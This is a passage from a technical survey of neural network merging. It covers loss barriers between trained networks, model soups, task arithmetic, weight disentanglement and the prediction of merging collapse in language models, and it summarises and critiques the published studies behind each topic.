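| Towards an aligned partner | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| Towards an unaligned partner | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
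| In a random direction | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The largest gain is about 18 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. This is small, but random directions produce no similar gain, so the direction toward another trained network must contain useful information. In another control, Kiss and colleagues kept each weight's distance from the first network but reversed the direction of about half of the changes, and accuracy fell by 0.08 to 0.09 points.

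The improved network does not seem to copy its partner's answers. At the greatest width, it corrected about 60 of the first network's mistakes per pair. On average, the partner had the right answer in 40.7 of these cases, and an unrelated third network was right almost as often, in 39.3. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the partner refines the first network's own predictions, but they leave the explanation open.

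Less accurate networks gained more. When the researchers deleted 95% of the weights, accuracy fell from about 94.5% to 74.6%, and moving the same short distance towards another network then added about 1.5 points. A small step can therefore help even where a larger one does harm, so a good result close to one of the original networks doesn't guarantee that their average will be good.

### What a remaining barrier means

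Some pairs of networks keep a barrier after every attempt at alignment, possibly because they solve the task in different ways. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. For example, replacing the background of a cow photo disrupts a network that relies on grass to recognise cows, but not one that relies on their shape.

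To create networks with different mechanisms, the researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the correct class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, which is easier to read than the picture. The researchers trained other networks on the same images without boxes, so these had to learn from the pictures. They found a barrier on the straight line between the two kinds of network, even after permutation. They also used training to find a simple curved path that connected the networks without a barrier.

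They then took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without boxes. At low and medium learning rates (the size of each training step), the fine-tuned network usually stayed connected to the original and kept using the box when one was present. At a high learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network learned to ignore the box. If every original training image had contained a box, even a low rate produced a barrier, because the network had learned nothing about the rest of the image and had to start again.

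Based on these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must use different mechanisms if no alignment can connect them linearly. They prove this only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data.

They also used the idea to change a network's mechanism. Their fine-tuning method adds one penalty that pushes the network away from the original until a loss barrier separates the two, and another that makes it respond alike to images with and without boxes. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,500 box-free images, for networks originally trained with boxes on 60% of their images.

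| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, unrelated picture | 83.4% | 8.8% |

On images without boxes, the two networks look almost equally good. Tests with a misplaced box show that the first network still relies on the box, while the second ignores it. The barrier alone doesn't explain this difference, because both penalties were necessary. A barrier might separate a network from its old mechanism without giving it a better one.

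Juneja and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar pattern in text classifiers fine-tuned from a shared pre-trained model on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The classifiers fell into clusters, with linear connections within each cluster and large loss barriers between clusters.

The clusters also behaved differently on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. A classifier might conclude that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge" because the words are the same. One cluster behaved as if it ignored word order, and another relied on simple rules about grammar. Because these models share a base, differences in neuron order are unlikely to cause the barriers between them. The study is therefore better evidence that barriers are linked to differences in mechanism than a comparison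 of networks trained from scratch, although it shows only a correlation. It also shows that fine-tunes of one base model can have large barriers between them.

A barrier probably doesn't always indicate different mechanisms. The two-neuron networks compute the same function but still have a barrier between them, and the swap that removes it is easy to find only because there are two neurons. Lubana and colleagues' conjecture allows for this by requiring that no alignment removes the barrier, but nobody can check every alignment of a large network. They also thought that symmetries other than permutations were unlikely to matter much. That may be true of the image networks they studied, but Theus and colleagues found that rotations removed a barrier between transformers that permutations had left in place. Before then, someone might have taken that barrier as a sign of different mechanisms.

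Width gives a similar reason to doubt that a barrier means two networks rely on different features. ResNet-20 networks of standard width keep a barrier after weight matching, but much wider ones do not. It is unclear why two narrow networks trained in the same way on the same images would rely on different features when two wide ones do not. The barrier seems at least as likely to come from imperfect matching or a shortage of spare neurons.

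### Connected networks can behave differently

Two networks with no barrier between them do not necessarily use the same mechanism. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the loss is constant along the straight line between any two solutions of a linear problem, whatever those solutions rely on.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. Let $s$ be 1 for the shape of a cow and −1 for the shape of a camel, and let $b$ be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier outputs $w_1 s + w_2 b$, and the right answer is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Network A has the weights (1, 0) and uses only the shape, while network B has (0, 1) and uses only the background. Since $s$ and $b$ are always equal in training, A, B and every network on the line between them give the right answer for every training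 photograph, so the loss barrier between A and B is zero.

For a cow on sand, A outputs 1, B outputs −1, and their average outputs 0, which is no answer. All three would have given the same results in a test on ordinary photographs.

There would be no hump along the line on photographs of cows on sand either, because the squared error rises smoothly from 0 at A, through 1 at the midpoint, to 4 at B. B's high loss is the warning sign, but a barrier measured against the weighted mean of the losses at the two ends does not account for that loss. Lubana and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, which they call mechanistic connectivity. Both networks must have a low loss on every altered version of the data, such as images with new backgrounds or misplaced boxes, and the path between them must have no barrier on any of these versions. Applying this standard requires guessing in advance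 which alterations matter.

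## Averaging fine-tunes of the same base model

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced the model soup, an average of the weights of many models fine-tuned from one base model on one dataset with different settings. The paper compares several ways of choosing which fine-tunes to include.

### The uniform soup and the greedy soup

A uniform soup is the plain average of all the fine-tunes. A greedy soup includes only the fine-tunes that don't make it worse:

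1. Set aside some training examples and measure each fine-tune's accuracy on them.
2. Sort the fine-tunes from most to least accurate, and start the soup with the first.
3. Average the next fine-tune into the soup and measure its accuracy again. If accuracy has fallen, take that fine-tune out.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

A greedy soup can't score below the best single model on the held-out examples used to build it, because the procedure starts with that model and adds another only if the score doesn't drop. This guarantee doesn't extend to new examples.

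In their main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, varying settings such as the learning rate, the length of training and the distortions applied to the images. They tested the resulting models on ImageNet and on five related test sets with harder or unusual images, such as sketches. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of the five other test sets |
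|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The greedy soup used only five of the 72 models and nearly matched the full ensemble. The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet, but better than anything else on the unusual images. With ViT-G, a much larger image model, the greedy soup used 14 of 58 fine-tunes and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the single model that did best on the held-out examples.

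Soups do not have all the advantages of ensembles. An ensemble is usually better calibrated than its members, meaning its confidence more closely matches how often it is right. When Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 fine-tunes that differed only in their random seed, accuracy improved for both the soup and the ensemble, but calibration improved only for the ensemble.

They also derived a formula for the difference in loss between a soup and an ensemble. For the midpoint of two models, and leaving out a factor that rescales confidence, it is

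$$L_{\text{soup}} - L_{\text{ensemble}} \approx \tfrac18\,(V - C)$$

$C$ is the curvature of the loss along the line between the two models, which is $d^\top H d$ in the earlier formula for averaging. $V$ measures how much the two models disagree in the scores they give to the likely answers. Positive curvature favours the soup and disagreement favours the ensemble. If the network's outputs were a linear function of its weights, $V$ and $C$ would be equal and the soup would match the ensemble. The formula predicted the real differences well, except for models fine-tuned at a high learning rate, which had moved far from the base.

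### When soups fail

Averaging also failed at high learning rates. When two CLIP models were both fine-tuned at a rate of 0.00003, error stayed low everywhere on the line between their weights. It also stayed low when one of the two was fine-tuned at a tenth of that rate, but an error barrier appeared when one was fine-tuned at ten times that rate.

The worst failures came from language models. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of BERT and T5 on four text classification tasks. They did 32 runs for each combination of model and task, with learning rates that varied by a factor of up to a thousand. The table shows four of the 20 combinations.

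| Model and task | Best single model | Uniform soup | Greedy soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, spotting paraphrases | 88.8 | 15.8 | 88.8 |
| T5-large, whether one sentence follows from another | 82.7 | 50.2 | 84.8 |
| T5-large, judging grammar | 61.7 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| T5-large, sentiment of film reviews | 96.3 | 96.0 | 96.3 |

The grammar score is a correlation, so 0.0 means the soup's answers were uncorrelated with the correct ones. The uniform soup beat the best single model in none of the 20 combinations, while the greedy soup beat it in ten.

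These collapses may have a simpler cause than epistasis. Some runs at the highest learning rates probably failed on their own, and a few very long task vectors can dominate an average. Distinguishing these explanations would require running each fine-tune alone at 1/32 of its strength, which Wortsman and colleagues did not do.

Later work partly explains why soups usually succeed. In a 2023 study described in the NeurIPS tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, Gueta and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on the same dataset end up in the same region of weight space. Models fine-tuned on different datasets for the same kind of task also end up near each other. However, Juneja and colleagues found that some text classifiers fine-tuned from the same base on the same task fell into separate clusters with barriers between them.

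### Why a shared base helps

Models fine-tuned from the same base stay close to it, and so to each other. Their task vectors, the changes fine-tuning made to the base's weights, are therefore short. Halving two short task vectors cuts their interaction to about a quarter, but only halves the part of the benefit that comes from the slope of the loss. So the shorter the task vectors, the less their interactions matter compared with the gains from fine-tuning.

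A second explanation is the link between task vectors and gradients. As Zhou and colleagues showed, adding task vectors matches joint training exactly after one full-dataset step, and after more steps the two differ by a term of order $\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gap opens because, from the second step on, each fine-tune computes its gradient at a point that ignores what the other fine-tunes have done. For two tasks and two steps, with the task vectors added at full strength and the same learning rate throughout, working through the algebra gives

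$$\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_{\text{joint}} \approx -\eta^2\,(H_A\, g_B + H_B\, g_A)$$

where $g$ is a task's gradient at the base and $H$ its table of second derivatives. Each task's curvature multiplies the other task's gradient, so the error comes entirely from the effect of one task's changes on the other task's slopes. Zhou and colleagues' general error term has the same ingredients, with each task's curvature multiplying the accumulated mismatch between its own gradient and the joint one.

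Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and two tasks both have the loss ½(1 − x)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each fine-tune reaches 0.19 after two steps, so adding the two task vectors gives 0.38. Joint training reaches 0.36, and the formula predicts the difference of 0.02 exactly. After ten steps, the sum is 1.30 and joint training reaches 0.89. The sum overshoots the target of 1 because each fine-tune computes its gradients without the other's changes to the weight.

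Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, so this account is useful only if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. On seven image tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that the first pass over the data usually contributed the largest share of the total gradient. Gradients from the first five passes had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from the first pass, where 1 means the same direction. Their bound on the error grows with the square of the number of passes, and they proved it only for simple feed-forward networks.

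The gradient account explains why averaging does little harm in model soups, but not why it helps. Two fine-tunes that use the same data and settings, with the whole dataset at each step, would be identical, so averaging them would change nothing. Any gain has to come from the random order of the data or from differences in the settings.

A shared starting point is also not enough. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) trained copies of an image model on eight tasks, starting every copy from the same random weights. The separate models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but the model made by adding their task vectors scored 5.5%, close to the untrained network's 5.3%. When the copies started from CLIP's pre-trained weights instead, the combined model scored 71.4%. This agrees with Frankle and colleagues' finding that most networks need some shared training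 before they separate, and it suggests pre-training does more than put the models near each other.

Fine-tuning moves models too far from the base for the network to behave linearly. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added the same eight task vectors to a linear approximation of CLIP around the base, instead of to CLIP itself, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. Successful merges therefore depend partly on non-linear effects, which the simplest explanation leaves out because it treats the network as linear.

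### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic works when each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on its own task. They call this weight disentanglement. If $D_t$ is the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, it requires

$$f\Big(x;\ \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\ \theta_0 + \alpha_i \tau_i) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } D_i \\ f(x;\ \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task} \end{cases}$$

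Disentanglement corresponds to what geneticists call zero epistasis, here between tasks. For example, if one task vector is for cars and another is for handwritten digits, adding the digit vector does not change the output on a photograph of a car, whether or not the car vector has been added. So f(11) equals f(10) and f(01) equals f(00), which makes the epistasis e zero. The translation into epistasis is an inference and does not come from the paper.

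Disentanglement is stricter than zero epistasis. If the digit vector lowered every car score by the same amount, whether or not the car vector was present, e would be zero but the weights would not be disentangled. Disentanglement also doesn't guarantee a good model. A merge with tiny coefficients could be perfectly disentangled and still have lost most of its skills because the task vectors were scaled down too far.

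Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from this ideal by counting how often the merged model chose a different label from the model with only the relevant task vector. For pairs of CLIP task vectors, such disagreements were rare near the base model and became more common when the coefficients rose above 1. This measure misses any interaction too weak to change a label.

They then fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, which improved disentanglement. Adding eight task vectors made this way gave 76.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% with vectors from ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage was smaller in the largest model they tested, where accuracy was 88.5% compared with 85.1%.

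Disentanglement may come from different tasks using different parts of the network, as the NK model would suggest. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that a nearly linear network is disentangled if no internal feature affects the output on more than one task, where a feature is the signal computed by one column of a weight matrix. They also prove that the columns for different tasks must then be at right angles, and they report that the angles between columns in CLIP cluster tightly around 90 degrees.

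That last observation is weak evidence, because two random vectors of 768 numbers are also usually within about four degrees of a right angle. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails when tasks share features, as real tasks often do. They propose a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight update towards right angles, and report that it improves several merging methods.

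The definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. This suits cars and digits, but a request in Japanese to write a program belongs to both a Japanese fine-tune and a coding fine-tune. Disentanglement would be the wrong goal there, since the changes from both fine-tunes should affect the answer. Disentanglement also can't explain soups, because every model in a soup trains on the same task.

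### Noise during training

If differences between runs are what make soups useful, the amount of randomness in training should matter. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, found that it does, and that several training settings act through a single quantity, the effective noise scale:

$$\tilde S = \frac{\eta}{B\,(1-\mu)}$$

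Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the batch size and $\mu$ is the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect on this quantity as halving the batch size.

In one experiment, image classifiers shared the first part of their training, then finished it independently. Raising the learning rate reduced the benefit of averaging when batches held 16 images, but increased it when they held 128 or 256. When plotted against the noise scale, these results fall on roughly the same curve, with the benefit rising with noise up to a point and then falling.

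The learning rate can change how much averaging helps without noticeably changing the accuracy of the separate models. On CIFAR-100, models trained at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.2 both had an accuracy of about 75%, but averaging pairs of them typically added 0.2 percentage points at the lower rate and 1.2 at the higher one. Models from the noisier, higher-rate runs had also learned less similar features, so averaging combined a wider range of features.

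The learning rate at which averaging helps most does not always produce the best merged model. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images, averaging helped most at a rate of 0.0001. But the separate models were much worse at that rate, so the best average came from models trained at 0.00003. That more moderate rate also worked best for combining models fine-tuned on two different satellite datasets. Models trained at 0.0001 merged badly with all the others.

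These results are consistent with the failures in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments. Runs with too little noise are nearly identical, while too much noise moves them out of the region where averaging works. Zhang and colleagues tested only one language model, a two-layer network trained on children's stories, so the best amount of noise for a large language model is still unknown.

### Model size

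Larger models seem to tolerate merging better. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found more disentanglement in larger CLIP models. Yadav and colleagues, cited in the tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, found that merges of larger language models came closer to the results of joint training. The choice of merging method also made less difference with a strong base model.

One reason may be that larger models can tolerate larger changes to their weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random changes of increasing size to the weights of several language models and tested them on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. In models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the scores stayed almost flat until the changes reached a certain size, then collapsed. The researchers call the flat region a basin, and found that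 basins grew with model size. In a model with half a billion weights, performance declined smoothly instead.

The flat floor appears only when the test marks each answer right or wrong. The probabilities the model gives to the answers change smoothly throughout, so its confidence can fall long before its score drops.

The effect of changing a model's weights depends on the direction of the change as much as its distance. Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction and found that even a very short move along it destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning directions fell between this extreme and random directions. Moving towards the developers' long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B had much the same effect as moving in a random direction, but the basin was narrower and steeper towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset unlike the original training data.

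A wide basin doesn't prove that averages will work. Chen and colleagues moved outwards from one model, and a region can extend a long way in most directions from its centre without being convex. In a star, for example, the midpoint between two tips can lie outside the shape. Staying in the basin also preserves only what the base model could already do. A new skill may not survive, because averaging two models halves the changes each one gained from fine-tuning.

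Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for new skills close to a model's original weights. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, and counted how often the altered model did better on a task. The share of altered models that improved grew steadily with model size. They describe improvements as rare near small models, and large models as surrounded by a thicket of experts.

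Across seven tasks in mathematics, coding, writing and chemistry, the random changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, and this specialisation also grew with model size. Some of the improvement was only in how answers were formatted. In one test on school mathematics problems, the final accuracy of 86.7% included 19.0 points from answers that the base model had got right but written in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems it had got wrong.

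To use the experts, Gan and Isola tried up to 5,000 random changes, kept the best 50 and combined the resulting models' answers by vote. This worked about as well as standard reinforcement learning methods. They did not average the weights. Doing so would leave each of the 50 changes at a fiftieth of its strength, so the result would probably be close to the base model, although nobody seems to have tested this.

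The thicket of specialists around a base model meets one of Kauffman's conditions for useful recombination, that good solutions lie near one another. But solutions near the same base model can still be good at different things. Larger models have more of these specialists, and the conflict between them also seems to grow with model size. Larger models may therefore be easier to improve with small changes, but the improvements may be no easier to combine.

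### Why soups are the easy case

The models in a soup share a base model and a task, which is about as favourable as Kauffman's conditions get. In his thesis, Crisostomi lists merging fine-tunes for the same task and merging fine-tunes for different tasks as separate problems. Dilution is a good reason to separate them. If two fine-tunes each raise the score of the right answer by 4, and the network is roughly linear between them, their average also raises it by 4. If only one of them has learned the task, the average raises it by 2. A soup can halve every task vector with little loss in performance because the other models supply the same skill.

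Selecting which models to average also makes averaging look more reliable than it is. The greedy soup in the main CLIP experiment rejected 67 of its 72 candidates. Its success shows that a simple search could find fine-tunes that average well, which is a weaker result than showing that fine-tunes of one base usually do. The uniform soups averaged every model, and on the language tasks some of them collapsed even though their models shared a base and a task.

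In one experiment with different tasks, Wortsman and colleagues averaged CLIP with versions fine-tuned on six datasets, including cars, food and textures. They tested the result on CIFAR-100, which none of the models had trained on. Accuracy was 6.4 points higher than the original CLIP's, though the gain depended heavily on which models they included. This is encouraging about general ability, but testing on CIFAR-100 can't show whether the averaged model could still recognise cars as well as the model fine-tuned on them.

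## Merging models with different skills

When different specialists are merged, each skill comes from only one parent, unlike in a model soup, where the parents share the same skill. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each skill remains after such a merge.

The researchers fine-tuned eight base models, including versions of Llama, Qwen2.5 and T5, training a separate copy of each for each of eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of short language tests. For each base model, they merged the eight resulting specialists using linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP. They define merging loss as the percentage by which the merged model scores below a specialist on that specialist's task, so a fall from 80 to 60 is a loss of 25%.

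The average loss ranged from 13.7% to 29.0% with linear averaging and from 21.2% to 66.1% with DARE, depending on the base model. Larger models did no better. With linear averaging, the Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion weights had losses of 13.7%, 17.4% and 19.0%, respectively. The loss also varied widely between tasks, as these accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B show.

| Task | Specialist | Linear average | TIES | DARE |
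|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 89.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
| Spotting paraphrases (MRPC) | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

Cao and colleagues call severe losses of this kind merging collapse. Some of them may be weak evidence of lost skill. A model scores 63.2% on duplicate questions by answering "not a duplicate" every time. On the pronoun task, guessing would score about 50%, so at 19.7% the merged model was either systematically wrong or gave answers that the scoring program did not accept.

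Different labelling conventions could explain the consistent errors. In GLUE's standard numbering, 0 means "follows" in RTE but "does not follow" in WNLI, the pronoun task, so a merged model that used RTE's convention would get WNLI backwards. If this guess is right, the conflict was between the specialists' labelling conventions, not their skills.

Cao and colleagues also tested LoRA adapters. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaving the base model's weights unchanged. The team merged 25 random groups of eight adapters from a public collection for the language model Mistral-7B. In two thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30%, and only one group kept every task within 10% of its specialist.

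### Tasks or methods

To find out whether the tasks or the merging method mattered more, Cao and colleagues used analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain. On GLUE, the p-value was 0.575 for the method and about $10^{-36}$ for the task. For the adapters, the values were 0.987 and about $10^{-7}$. They conclude that some combinations of tasks are incompatible regardless of the merging method.

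The evidence that the merging method hardly matters is weaker than it looks from these figures. Linear averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP gave almost identical scores on the Qwen models, probably because all three came close to a plain average, so they count as little more than one method. DARE did much worse. On the 40 results for Qwen2.5-7B alone, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.003 for the effect of method. TIES changed which tasks suffered. On Qwen2.5-3B, it cut the loss on paraphrases from 15.6% to 6.6% but raised the loss on judging whether a sentence answers a question from 8.2% to 26.9%.

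Dilution may also explain much of the collapse, since averaging eight models leaves each task vector at an eighth of its strength. Dilution would affect some tasks far more than others, because a base model that can almost do a task needs only a small part of the task vector. Cao and colleagues could have tested this by running each specialist alone with its task vector scaled to an eighth, but they did not.

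### Conflicts between hidden states

Cao and colleagues then looked for a way to predict collapse before merging. They merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists and compared the losses with five measures of conflict. Four use only the weights; one of these is the share of weights that two task vectors change in opposite directions. The fifth uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network's layers compute on the way to an answer. To calculate it, the researchers ran both specialists in a pair on five examples from each task and measured the distance between their hidden states in the last layer.

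Only the hidden states predicted the losses with statistical significance. Their p-values were between 0.001 and 0.006 for every method except DARE, while every weight measure had a p-value of at least 0.085. With 28 pairs, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 for the hidden states and about 0.33 for the best weight measure. The advantage is moderate, and the pairs are not independent because each specialist appears in seven of them.

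In the merge of all eight specialists, the two tasks with the most unusual hidden states, duplicate questions and pronouns, also had the largest losses under linear averaging. Cao and colleagues tried to use this pattern to choose better groups of adapters to merge. In one group, where a single task had lost 70.8% under TIES, they replaced that task with ones whose hidden states were closer to the rest, and the worst loss fell to between 17% and 20%. But no other task in the original group had lost as much as 19%, so removing the worst one would have had much the same effect.

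Other work suggests that weights alone are a poor guide. In *PermDoRA* (2026), merging methods that account for the geometry of the weights did not substantially reduce interference between adapters, although the experiments covered few models and domains. Zhu compared four merging methods in merges that had lost much of their performance. Ranking the methods by the distance between the merged model's hidden states and a specialist's gave the correct order, but ranking them by the amount of interaction in the outputs did not.

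### A bound on how well any merge can do

Cao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between the hidden states of any two specialists, averaged over inputs, and let $d$ be how many numbers a hidden state contains. Distortion is the squared distance from the merged model's hidden states to those of the specialist it matches worst. The introduction to their paper states that no weighted average can achieve a distortion below

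$$\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,\Delta^2$$

This is wrong for two models. The midpoint between two points is $\Delta/2$ from each, so its distortion is $\Delta^2/4$. For a language model, $d$ is in the thousands, and the formula gives almost $\Delta^2/2$, twice the true minimum.

The theorem later in the paper is instead that some weighted average has a distortion no higher than the formula's value, and that no merge can have a distortion below $\Delta^2/4$. So the formula is an upper bound on the lowest achievable distortion, not a lower bound. It comes from Jung's theorem of 1901, which gives the size of ball needed to enclose any set of points with a given maximum distance between them.

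The best distortion reaches the ceiling only if the set includes $d+1$ points that are all $\Delta$ apart. In two dimensions, these are the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the sides have length 1, the centre is about 0.577 from each corner, and the square of that distance is 1/3, which matches the formula for $d = 2$. If hidden states have 2,048 numbers, reaching the ceiling would take 2,049 specialists that are all equally far apart.

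For a realistic number of models, a tighter ceiling follows from the same theorem, because $N$ points never span more than $N-1$ dimensions:

$$\frac{N-1}{2N}\,\Delta^2$$

This gives $0.25\Delta^2$ for two models, $0.33\Delta^2$ for three and $0.44\Delta^2$ for eight. The step is an inference from Jung's theorem and does not appear in the paper. It matters because Cao and colleagues suggest rejecting a merge when the value from their formula exceeds the acceptable distortion. For two models, their rule requires twice as much tolerance as necessary.

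The theorem also does little to explain collapse. It assumes that every weighted average of the specialists has a low training loss, which rules out collapse on the training data. It also assumes that an averaged model's hidden states are the average of the specialists' hidden states, which does not follow from a low loss. And it compares the merged model with every specialist on every input, although a merged model only needs to resemble the mathematics specialist on mathematics inputs. The correlation between hidden states and losses does not depend on the theorem.

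### Does mergeability belong to a model?

If some tasks lose more than others whatever the method, some fine-tunes may merge better than others. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do, and defines a fine-tune's mergeability as its average score on its own task after merging with randomly chosen partners. This resembles mixability in genetics, which rates a gene variant by its average performance across partners.

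In their main experiment, each fine-tune was meant to teach the model one fact. They gave Llama-3.2-3B 1,931 multiple-choice questions and kept the 824 it got wrong. For each of these, they trained an adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page, and 639 adapters corrected the answer. They then repeatedly merged each successful adapter with random sets of others, typically 50 at a time, and recorded how often the correction survived. The results did not fit the pattern expected if every correction were equally likely to survive.

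The best predictor of whether an adapter's effect survived merging was how well the base model already did without it. Corrections to single facts survived more often when the base model had given the right answer almost as much probability as the wrong answer it ranked first. Among 81 adapters for whole tasks, those for tasks the base model already did well also survived better. The size of an adapter's changes made little difference for single facts, but the whole-task adapters that survived worst had unusually large changes.

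Dilution would produce the same pattern. Suppose the right answer starts 0.5 points behind the wrong one on one question and 2 points behind on another, and each question has an adapter that adds 4 points to the right answer. At full strength, both adapters put the right answer ahead. At a quarter of their strength, each adds only 1 point, which is enough for the first question but not for the second. Rahamim and colleagues propose giving more weight to fine-tunes for tasks the base model does badly, which also counters dilution. In a test on four tasks, this preserved more of the weak skills with little loss of the strong ones.

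To test whether an adapter's partners affect how well it merges, Rahamim and colleagues took adapters that had survived every merge and combined them with partners of high, medium or low mergeability. The adapters' scores hardly changed, and they conclude that mergeability is mainly a property of the fine-tune. The test is lenient because it uses only the most robust adapters and compares groups of partners, so any unusually bad pairings would tend to average out.

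Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, argue that mergeability is not a property of a single model. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. For each pair, they calculated 28 measures of similarity before merging, then fitted a weighted sum of these measures to the merged models' accuracy. They tested each sum on pairs involving a task they had left out of the fitting.

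The predictions correlated with the actual results at between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the method and the version of CLIP. The most useful measures also varied. On average, two methods shared 64% of their top five measures, and the measures' effects had the same direction 79% of the time. The most consistent predictor was the distance between the two models' loss gradients on a few examples. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under every method.

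Some apparent differences between merging methods may come from how strongly each model's changes are applied. Zhou and colleagues found that plain averaging and task arithmetic depend on different measures. For two models, though, plain averaging is the same as task arithmetic with a coefficient of one half, so the two methods can differ only in that coefficient.

Plant breeders have a way of separating these claims. They cross many lines with one another and describe the result of each cross as

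$$y_{AB} = \mu + g_A + g_B + s_{AB}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all crosses, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are how much better than average each parent does across all its partners, and $s_{AB}$ is the effect specific to the pair. Rahamim and colleagues measure something close to $g$. Zhou and colleagues predict $y$ from comparisons between the two models, which does not show how much of the variation comes from $s$. The two results are therefore compatible, and the 190 pairs of image models would be well suited to separating the terms. Rahamim and colleagues' results also show that the merging method matters, since plain averaging left more adapters with a perfect score than TIES or KnOTS, a method designed for merging adapters.

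### Predicting collapse from distance

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, by Seungyoon Lee and colleagues, tests a predictor that needs only the weights. At each weight, they calculate the variance of the specialists' changes. With changes of +0.4 and −0.2, the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09. They call the average of this variance over many weights the interference $I$, and for $K$ specialists merged with coefficient $c$, their risk score is

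$$c\,\sqrt{I/K}$$

For two models, the variance at each weight is a quarter of the squared difference between their values, so the score mostly measures how far apart the models are. Song and Zheng give an upper bound on how far the averaged model's loss can rise above its parents' mean loss, and this bound grows with the square of the distance between the parents. Distant models may still merge well, because the loss can fall below the bound.

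Lee and colleagues tested 22 merges from four model families. Seven were destructive, and most of these fell more than ten points below the base model on general tests. The other 15 stayed within a point of the base model or beat it. The score flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the other 15. Lee and colleagues also made 14 predictions before evaluating the merges and got 12 right, compared with the nine they would have got right by predicting "harmless" every time.

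The five flagged merges are limited evidence because three of them combine the same coding model with the same mathematics model or one of its descendants, and have almost identical scores. The overall size of the changes also predicted collapse about as well as the variance did. The harmless merges had a larger share of conflicting signs than the merges that collapsed, which is further evidence against the explanation behind TIES.

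One of the two destructive merges that the score did not flag combined a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version. The two task vectors were nearly identical, so the variance was very low. Yet the merged model averaged 39.3 on the general tests, compared with 68.1 for the base. With the default coefficient, this merge adds about half of their shared change to the base. Adding half of the coding model's change may be enough to produce a bad model. If so, the cause is curvature along one task vector, not conflict between skills.

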